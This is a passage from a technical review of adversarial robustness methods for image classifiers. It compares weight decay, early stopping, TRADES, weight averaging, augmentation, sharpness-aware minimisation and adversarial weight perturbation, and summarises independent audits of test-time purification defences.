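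Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) compare weight decay with adversarial training in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. For a linear classifier, adversarial training amounts to subtracting the perturbation budget from each image's distance to the decision boundary. This shifts the loss, whereas weight decay rescales it. If the shift is larger than most of the distances, it moves nearly all the images to the wrong side of the boundary, and training can become unstable. Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, but their experiments support a much narrower claim.

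Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.1. With the stronger decay, the clean error rate fell from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling the network took larger perturbations, which looked more like the target digits. However, they compared adversarial versions of only ten images and did not measure robust accuracy. They also say weight decay seems to help less as networks become more non-linear.

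Galloway and colleagues used logistic regression to tell threes from sevens, and allowed attacks an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. They attacked with FGSM, which is a fair test because it is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier. The original classifier by Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 99% under attack and 1.6% on clean images. A classifier with weight decay and a better starting point had an error rate of 59% under attack and 4% on clean images. Training on FGSM examples gave about the same clean error rate as weight decay, but only about 29% under attack. Galloway and colleagues object that changing a small number of well-chosen pixels reduces the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance. This is a fair criticism of training against one norm, but adversarial training clearly did better than weight decay against ℓ∞ attacks.

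On CIFAR-10, they compared a four-layer network with fewer than 200,000 parameters to the much larger adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. They appear to have trained the small network on PGD examples too, and with label smoothing, so the comparison does not test weight decay alone. Under 20-step PGD, the larger network was more accurate at every budget up to about 40/255, five times the usual budget. The small network was more accurate at larger budgets, but its accuracy had already fallen to around 15% at 16/255. Its advantage was clearest when they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values within each image, which left it with 63.1% accuracy and the larger network with 31.7%.

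In the same experiment, stacking helped at budgets below 16/255, where the small network was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate under PGD with weight decay than without it. The team mentions this only briefly, but later work on larger networks found gains of a similar size.

### Why robust learning can need more data

Weight decay may help adversarial training because learning to resist an attack needs more data than learning to classify clean images, as Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018. A network trained on too little data ends up with many small errors in its weights. These errors tend to cancel out on clean images, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

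Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values. Each averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A learner can use the pixel values of a single labelled image as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing their signs if the image belongs to the second class. For a new image, the correct class leads by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights have an average size of about 4.1, most of which is noise. An attacker who moves every pixel value by 0.5 can reduce the lead by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong.

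One labelled image was enough for high clean accuracy, but not for robustness. A learner with 25 labelled images can average them, which reduces the noise in each weight to 1 and the average size of a weight to about 1.17. The same attack then reduces the lead by only about 5,800, and nearly every answer stays right.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how badly adversarial training overfits in practice. Robust accuracy on the test images rises until shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then falls for the rest of training. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, and so does clean accuracy on both sets, so a trainer who watches only clean accuracy would see no reason to stop. This decline, called robust overfitting, is slower than catastrophic overfitting and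 also affects training with multi-step attacks. Their error rates under PGD convert to these accuracies:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best during training | End of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

For ImageNet, the team continued training a published model, and the final accuracy varied by about nine points. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 lost much less, between one and three points.

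Neither lowering the learning rate more gradually nor widening the network prevented the decline. The gradual schedule smoothed the curve but gave a lower peak than a sudden cut. Wider networks were more robust at their peak and at the end of training, but they still lost accuracy after the peak.

Early stopping avoids most of the drop in robust accuracy from overfitting. The trainer sets aside some training images, regularly attacks the network on them and keeps the weights that did best. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and obtained a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best weights from the run, chosen on the test set itself, reached 53.3%.

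Early stopping also changes how much credit earlier improvements deserve. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for a clean image and for an attacked version of it:

$$L(x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta),\,p(x)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart two such lists are. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above earlier adversarial training, but that result used weights from soon after the learning rate fell. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy was only 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same attack.

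### Penalties and augmentation compared with early stopping

Rice and colleagues then tested whether standard remedies for overfitting could do better than early stopping. They tried ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights (the ℓ2 penalty is weight decay). They also tried two augmentations, cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Finally, they added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, using labels from an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best setting of each method.

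| Added to adversarial training | End of training | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra photographs | 52.9% | 59.8% |

None of the penalties or augmentations alone matched early stopping. The largest gain from adding one to early stopping was 0.4 points, for mixup. A gain this small means little, because the "best" column uses the weights with the highest test accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that weak penalties did not prevent overfitting and strong ones made the network worse overall. Only the extra photographs clearly helped, but accuracy then fluctuated by more than four points at the end of training, so this method also needed early stopping.

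Pang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues tried only weight-decay values that differed by factors of ten, starting from 0.0005. Their standard recipe already used 0.0005, so the comparison could not show how much that value contributed.

### How far the basic settings move robust accuracy

Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 published versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight 0.0005 and four 0.0001. Training lasted between 30 and 300 passes through the data. The team changed one setting at a time to see how much each mattered. The next table shows the effect of weight decay on WideResNet-34-10 at 8/255, with early stopping throughout.

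| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training, clean | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | – | – |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 5.76 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.15 under a ten-step PGD attack. Few defences proposed as additions to adversarial training have gained as much in a fair test. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so someone tuning on clean images would not find the better value. Pang and colleagues suggest that stronger decay keeps the decision boundary further from the images and delays robust overfitting.

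The table also helps to explain a disagreement about whether TRADES beats plain adversarial training. At equal weight decay, TRADES is ahead by about two points. But plain adversarial training at 0.0005, the value Rice and colleagues used, beats TRADES at 0.0002, the value in the original TRADES code. This may be why Rice and colleagues saw no advantage for TRADES. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used 0.0005 throughout and found that TRADES with early stopping did better.

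Other settings can matter nearly as much. In Pang and colleagues' tests, training a ResNet-18 with Adam instead of the usual stochastic gradient descent with momentum lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 on the WideResNet lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate in proportion reversed most of the drop. Gradually increasing the learning rate or the attack budget at the start of training made little difference.

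The choice of test attack can hide a loss of robustness. Stopping the training attack early weakens the examples that the network learns from. One version of this technique raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56%. It lowered accuracy by only 0.36 points under ten-step PGD, but by 2.47 points under AutoAttack.

A new defence trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 therefore starts with an advantage of about 3.5 points over a published baseline trained at 0.0002. Results also vary by a smaller amount between runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times and measured a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%. If 0.23 is the standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a half-point gain from one run of each method could easily be due to chance.

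### Weight averaging makes augmentation useful

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every update:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues from the current weights θ, but the finished network predicts with their running average θ′. With a decay rate of τ = 0.999, the latest 1,000 updates make up about 63% of the average. At a batch size of 512 on CIFAR-10, that is roughly the last ten passes through the training data.

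Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging consistently improved robustness. Without extra data, it improved on plain adversarial training by about as much as TRADES did. They combined it with TRADES, a larger network and the smooth activation function SiLU, and reached 57.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This was 3.46 points above the previous best without extra data, but the result does not isolate the effect of averaging. Like Rice and colleagues, they found that augmentation beyond random crops and flips did not help.

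In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain why augmentation had failed and how weight averaging changes the result. Averaging still suffers from robust overfitting, because the better weights from earlier in training gradually lose influence on the average. Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that averaging would help more if robust accuracy stayed high long enough for the average to be made up of good weights. Augmentation can keep robust accuracy high, even when it does not raise the peak.

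Without averaging, for example, mixup's best robust accuracy was well below that of ordinary random cropping, but it did not decline late in training. With averaging, mixup overtook random cropping. CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another, also avoided the decline. Its peak without averaging was about as high as that of random cropping, so it gained the most from averaging. Cutout reached the same peak but overfit, and it gained less.

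They measured the gains on a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES for 400 passes through the data. The baseline already used weight averaging and random crops. Switching to CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points, and mixup raised it by 0.91. CutMix and three similar patch-based methods also raised accuracy on clean images, by 1.54 points on average. With CutMix, their best model reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with 57.20% for Gowal and colleagues' model.

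This evidence is stronger than that behind most claims for a stacked method. The baseline was the best published recipe without extra data, and the team chose the stopping point on separate images. The attack combined two versions of Auto-PGD with another that targets each wrong class. Gowal and colleagues found that the same combination came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on two published models. The CutMix gain is about thirteen times the 0.23-point variation between runs. The 0.91-point gain from mixup is less certain, because the team kept the better of only two runs for each setting. They also report improvements on CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

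Rebuffi and colleagues think weight averaging works like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. They found that networks saved at different points in training had the same overall accuracy but misclassified different images, and averaging their weights combines their strengths. Neither weight averaging nor augmentation searches for perturbations, so this account gives no reason to expect robustness from them without adversarial training, and averaging fragile networks would probably produce another fragile network.

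### Extra and generated images

More data helps adversarial training more than any of these regularisers. Gowal and colleagues trained ten networks without extra data and ten with the 500,000 extra photographs that Rice and colleagues had used. The photographs raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%, and the gain varied little between runs. With their best recipe, robust accuracy rose from 57.20% to 65.88%. They also found that the result can depend significantly on how the photographs are selected and used.

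The improvement fits the argument that robust learning needs more data. Rebuffi and colleagues found that adding the 500,000 photographs eliminated robust overfitting but that weight averaging still raised robust accuracy, so averaging does more than repair overfitting.

Generated images can supply data where suitable photographs are scarce. For example, synthetic images raised the certified accuracy of a mid-sized LipNeXt by more than 11 points. LipNeXt does not train on adversarial examples, so a shortage of data can limit robust methods other than adversarial training.

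## Seeking flat minima: one idea used alone and in combination

Weight averaging tends to lead to a flat minimum, a set of weights around which the training loss stays low. Flatness should help a network generalise, because the loss surface for new images differs slightly from the one for the training images. This difference can raise the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but has little effect at a flat one. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for flat minima directly.

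SAM alone makes an ordinary network harder to fool, but only when the perturbations are much smaller than the usual budgets. Adding the same idea to adversarial training raises robust accuracy at the standard budget by up to about three points.

### The SAM update

SAM chooses weights w that keep the loss low even after the worst small change v to them:

$$\min_w\; \max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(w+v)$$

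For each batch of images, the trainer computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction, which raises the loss. The trainer then computes a second gradient at this worse point, returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient there:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The two gradients take four passes through the network, compared with two in ordinary training.

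Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss has two minima. At a distance t from the minimum, the loss is 0.10 + 50t² near the first and 0.12 + t² near the second. Ordinary training favours the first minimum because its loss is lower. SAM with ρ = 0.1 favours the second because the highest loss within that distance is 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the first.

Adversarial training looks for a separate perturbation of each image, whereas SAM looks for one change to the weights that raises the average loss over the batch. SAM trains the network only on unperturbed images, so it counts as non-adversarial even though it solves a min-max problem.

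### How much robustness SAM gives alone

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, SAM or ten-step adversarial training. The table gives the models' CIFAR-10 accuracies under a ten-step PGD attack, averaged over three runs.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 32/255 |
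|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

SAM raised accuracy at the ℓ2 budget by 12.7 points without reducing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy at the same budget from 21.2% to 36.2% and clean accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%.

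An overlapping team repeated the work with AutoAttack in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024). They report that SAM raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 32/255 from 31.7% to 51.8%, while adversarial training reached 84.8%. The gain under AutoAttack is slightly larger than under their PGD attack, so gradient masking probably does not explain it. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%, and adversarial training reached 32.8%.

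The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with the Adam optimiser. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the fairer baseline, reached 11.4%. The gain also depends on the architecture. With what appears to be a milder SAM setting, it was 11.9 points on the ResNet-18 but only 2.4 on a WideResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. The baseline also differs between the two papers, with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeping 51.7% under ten-step ℓ2 PGD in the first and 41.5% in the second.

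All these budgets are small. The largest ℓ2 budget in these tests, 32/255, is a quarter of the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 (about 128/255). It lets an attacker change every pixel value by only about 0.6/255. The ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 are an eighth and a quarter of the standard 8/255.

Wei and colleagues did not attack their networks at 8/255, but a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. SAM's true robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore can't exceed what they measured at 2/255, which was 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. It is probably close to zero, since Finlay and Oberman's ordinary CIFAR-10 network did better at 2/255, with 29.18%, and kept only 1.06% at 8/255.

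### The claimed duality and its toy model

Zhang and colleagues describe SAM and adversarial training as duals, and Wei and colleagues had already argued that the two are closely related. Both papers illustrate the connection with a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx. For a given δ and a single image, some Δ has the same effect, so a network that tolerates changes to its weights might also tolerate changes to its input. But each image would need a different Δ, while SAM applies the same one to the whole batch. The argument therefore makes some robustness plausible but gives no estimate of how much.

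Wei and colleagues make the connection precise by analysing a linear classifier for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one robust feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d fragile features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. Here η is a small positive number, not the learning rate. The attacker can change every feature by less than η, which never flips the sign of the robust feature but makes each fragile feature less predictive of y.

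If every fragile feature has a weight of 1, the weight on the robust feature that gives the highest clean accuracy is

$$w^*=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2\eta}$$

Adversarial training with budget ε replaces η with η − ε, which increases this weight. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the weight is 11.0 after ordinary training and 22.0 after adversarial training with ε = 0.05. Wei and colleagues prove that SAM also increases the weight. They estimate that SAM with a weight perturbation of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3.

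This estimate is too large, because the proof drops a factor of 1/(2d) when it approximates the normal distribution. Restoring that factor gives 1 + ε²/(3d). With 100 fragile features and a weight perturbation of 1, the weight rises from 11.0 to 11.02, not to 18.3. The direction of the effect is the same after the correction, but the model is no longer evidence that SAM makes much difference.

The model also makes strong simplifying assumptions: the classifier is linear, all the fragile features are equally useful, training minimises the error rate itself, and SAM perturbs only the weight on the robust feature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to multi-layer networks. The analysis gives a reason why SAM might favour robust features, but it does not explain the measured gain of about 20 points.

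### SAM as a light substitute

Neither team claims that SAM matches adversarial training. Wei and colleagues recommend SAM when clean accuracy must not fall and training can't take much more computation. SAM doubled the computation of ordinary training, while their ten-step adversarial training added about ten times the ordinary amount. Zhang and colleagues add that some faster versions of SAM take less time than single-step adversarial training.

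Clean accuracy is a weak reason to choose SAM over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 had almost the same clean accuracy as SAM, 94.5% against 94.7%, but 20 points more robust accuracy. The reason is stronger on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training at the same budget had 74.8% clean accuracy and SAM had 78.7%. A user who cannot give up four points there might reasonably choose SAM if protection against very small perturbations is enough.

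SAM's computational advantage depends on comparing it with ten-step adversarial training. Single-step adversarial training takes four passes, the same as SAM, and on CIFAR-10 it rarely collapses at perturbation budgets as small as 1/255 or 2/255. It is the more relevant comparison at those budgets, though the faster versions of SAM could still save some time.

SAM may be more useful against attacks that adversarial training did not prepare for. Against Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels, a CIFAR-100 network trained with stronger SAM kept 8.1% accuracy. This was higher than the accuracy of six of the eight adversarially trained networks, though all the figures were low. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews, SAM reduced the success rates of two word-substitution attacks from 22.7% to 17.1% and from 84.1% to 74.5%. Adding examples from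 either attack to the training data gave slightly better protection against that attack than SAM did, but worse protection against the other.

### Adding the weight step to adversarial training

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) perturb both the images and the weights. Each iteration of their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), first uses ten-step PGD to find adversarial images. It then takes one step in the weights that raises the loss on those images, computes the gradient at the altered weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

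AWP limits the change in each layer's weights to a fraction γ of their size, usually 0.5%. A fixed limit would have different effects in networks that make the same predictions. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 in a ReLU network and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but a change of fixed size would then matter less in the first layer and more in the second.

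The extra step adds about 8% to training time, because ten-step adversarial training already needs eleven pairs of passes and AWP adds one more. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three rows use a WideResNet-34-10 and the last two a WideResNet-28-10.

| Adversarial training recipe | Clean | Clean with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
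| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| With pre-training on other images | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| With extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

These gains are better supported than those of most stacked methods. Wu and colleagues averaged five runs, with standard deviations below 0.4 points, and compared the best weights from each training run, so the gains don't merely reflect AWP's avoidance of robust overfitting. Their baselines were also sound. Plain adversarial training reached 52.60%, slightly above the 52.19% that Pang and colleagues later obtained from a tuned recipe on the same architecture. However, Wu and colleagues chose the best weights by test accuracy, which slightly inflates every figure.

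With extra photographs, AWP's gain shrinks to only 0.52 points, and clean accuracy falls by 1.44 points. More data and weight perturbation both reduce overfitting, so a network trained on plenty of data may gain less from AWP.

Zhang and colleagues tested seeking flat minima alone and combined with adversarial training, at the same small ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.8% with SAM alone, 84.8% with adversarial training, and 86.3% with adversarial training plus AWP. Perturbing the weights added 20 points to an ordinary network's accuracy, which still left it 33 points below adversarial training, and added only 1.5 points to an adversarially trained network's accuracy.

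### The gap between training and test robustness

AWP greatly narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, partly by lowering accuracy on the training images. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured this effect on a ResNet-18, along with sharpness, the average rise in adversarial loss after random changes to the weights. The accuracies below are converted from their robust error rates. The training accuracy and sharpness are from the end of training.

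| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with | Training images | Test images, end | Test images, early stopping | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 |
| AWP | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks flat minima | 53.9% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 |
| Limits on the size of weights | 61.0% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0.41 |
| SiLU activations | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 |
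| Extra unlabelled photographs | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 |

AWP cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 52.1 points to 11.2. Of that 40.9-point reduction, 32.4 points came from lower accuracy on the training images and 8.5 from higher accuracy on the test images. When both networks were trained with early stopping, the one trained with AWP was only one point more accurate on the test images. The test used 1,000 images, so a difference that small could be due to chance, though the larger study by Wu and colleagues suggests it is real.

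### Does flatness cause the gain?

Flatness and robustness change together during adversarial training. Wu and colleagues found that the adversarial loss stayed flat around the weights until test robustness peaked, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Stutz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between sharpness and adversarial test loss across many networks. The correlation fell to 0.54 when they measured sharpness in the worst direction, which is the kind of sharpness AWP is designed to reduce.

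AWP gives some causal evidence that flatness improves robustness, because it changes flatness deliberately and robustness improves. But it also makes the network fit the training images less closely, which could explain the improvement on its own. The results in the table fit this explanation at least as well. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest network, but with early stopping it was less robust than plain adversarial training. SiLU produced the sharpest network and still improved on the baseline. Early stopping itself finds flatter minima, so flatness may still help prevent overfitting, but seeking even more of it does not reliably help.

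Wu and colleagues also report evidence that flattening the loss does not by itself make a network more robust. Large random changes to the weights during training flattened the loss but lowered test robustness, and so did making AWP too strong. They conclude that a flat minimum helps only if the network is already robust on its training images.

This condition matters for SAM, which flattens the loss on clean images, where the network has not learned to resist attacks. Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness of the clean loss can't be expected to track robustness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that SAM often ends at minima that are sharper by several standard measures. SAM's small robustness gain may therefore come from something other than flatness.

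Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason why a flat loss can be misleading. For one image, they measure the sharpness of the last layer as

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where w is the layer's weights, φ its input and p_j the predicted probability of class j. The sum is 0.5 if a two-class network is undecided and about 0.02 if it gives one class 99%, whether or not that class is correct. Confidence alone can therefore make the loss flat. Walter and colleagues observed that attacks often carry an image through a sharp region into a large flat one, where the network is confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness protects an image against small perturbations but gives no assurance about larger ones.

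Scaling up the scores, which masks gradients, also distorts this measure of flatness. Multiplying all the last-layer weights by 100 makes the first factor 10,000 times larger, but in a confident network the sum shrinks by a far larger factor. The loss therefore looks almost perfectly flat, although no decision boundary has moved.

Even the guarantee for small perturbations is now in dispute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that the derivation leaves out the slope of the loss at each image. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes with respect to the weights average to zero over the training set, but those for individual images need not be zero. In the counterexample, three inputs, all equal to 1, have the labels 1, 1 and 0, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of two-thirds. Changing an input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for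 class 1 by 0.00232, over 210 times the rise that the formula allows.

Opazo also shows that adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the sharpness measure without changing any prediction. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, this distortion started at about 10 to 12% and weight decay then shrank it towards zero, so it is unlikely to have made many comparisons misleading. Omitting the slope from the bound matters more. When Opazo perturbed the last layer's inputs in five such networks within the radius calculated from curvature alone, the loss rose by more than the guaranteed limit in 24.43% of cases. The corrected bound includes the slope, so a certificate requires the loss to have a small slope as well as low curvature. The correction does not affect the observation that adversarial examples often lie in flat regions.

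## Defences added at prediction time: purification, ensembling and activation filtering

Some defences add a step when a network makes a prediction, such as cleaning the image or filtering the network's internal values. Most of them don't change training, so a defender can add them to almost any existing classifier, even one that would be expensive to retrain, without guessing in advance which perturbations an attacker will use. They should also combine easily with adversarial training. *Keep It Real* (2025) points out that purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, should work independently of any robustness in the classifier itself.

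In independent tests, most of these defences gave far less protection than their designers had reported, and some made adversarially trained classifiers easier to fool.

### Why they are hard to attack fairly

If the added step is random, the attacker needs EoT, and averaging over 20 draws makes each attack step about 20 times as expensive.

Differentiating through a long computation can also exhaust an attacker's memory. With a hundred cleaning steps, the attacker normally has to store the intermediate results of every step. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few of these results and recomputes the rest, which takes more time. The gradient can also vanish or explode over that many steps.

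Other defences solve a small optimisation problem for every image, for example by taking 40 gradient steps that make the image look less suspicious. Differentiating through those steps requires second derivatives, and an attack that omits them targets a simplified version of the defence.

All of this makes a weak evaluation likely. RobustBench excludes most of these defences for that reason, so the evidence comes from separate audits.

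### Nine defences compared with the models beneath them

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that run an iterative procedure for each prediction. Some purify the input, and others adapt the model's weights or internal activations to the image. Seven use an additional network, and three involve randomness.

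The audit also measured the static model, which is the same classifier without the added step. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at 2/255.

| Defence | What it does at prediction time | Time per prediction | Reported | Audit | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes features through a differential equation with stable end points | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
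| Hedge defence | Moves the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Moves the image to raise confidence in the current answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | Moves the image until a detector rates it as unperturbed | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | Moves the image to restore structure found in natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
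| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations in each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | Moves the image until two altered views get the same output | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Learned purification (Qian and colleagues, 2021) | Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adaptive denoising purification (ADP) | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

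The static models in the first five rows are adversarially trained, so these rows show the effect of stacking another defence on adversarial training. None of the five additions helped. AID-purifier was the most clearly harmful, with a drop of 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. The losses for the hedge defence and contrastive purification are less certain. The hedge defence made almost no difference on two other adversarially trained models, and the audit ran contrastive purification on smaller batches than its designers did, which may have weakened it.

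ADP improved the most over its static model, but that model had no robustness, and ADP's 33.7% accuracy under attack is well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later measured a similar 33.48%. They also attacked SODEF by backpropagating through its differential equation, which reduced its accuracy to 49.28%, over four points below that of the static model.

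Several of the original evaluations had attacked only the static model and copied the resulting images to the defended one. This can overstate robustness because AutoAttack returns the unperturbed image whenever it fails. It often fails against a robust static model, so many of the copied "adversarial" images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead copied perturbations that raised the loss even when they had not fooled the static model, and SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

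The anti-adversary defence could not have worked even in principle, because it moves an image towards greater confidence in the classifier's existing answer and so almost never changes that answer. But it flattens the loss, which hinders any attack that relies on gradients or scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Adversarial examples transferred from the static model reduced both figures to 63.7%.

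To attack self-supervised purification, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the purifier's intermediate images, which pushes the whole sequence towards a wrong answer. FGSM had often been a stronger attack than PGD in the original tests, which was already a warning sign.

### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification became the best-known defence of this kind after the audit. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A purifier first adds a limited amount of noise to the incoming image x:

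$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e$$

Here e is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the purifier adds more noise. The purifier then runs the denoising steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoiser should rebuild a natural image. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object. Unlike randomised smoothing, the usual version classifies a single randomly purified image and gives no certificate of robustness.

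The noise hides a perturbation less well than a comparison of single pixels suggests. After 100 of the 1,000 noise steps in Lee and Kim's schedule, α is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by 0.06 on that scale, so in any one pixel the noise is about five times as large. But if the perturbation changes all 3,072 values, its length after scaling by √α is about 3.3, ten times the standard deviation of the noise along that direction. The perturbation is therefore still easy to detect in the noisy image, and protection depends on the denoiser, a neural network that an attacker can also try to fool.

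Purifiers also seem to rarely restore the clean image, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which reports that they more often smooth the perturbation into a weaker, consistent change.

### From 74% to below 20%

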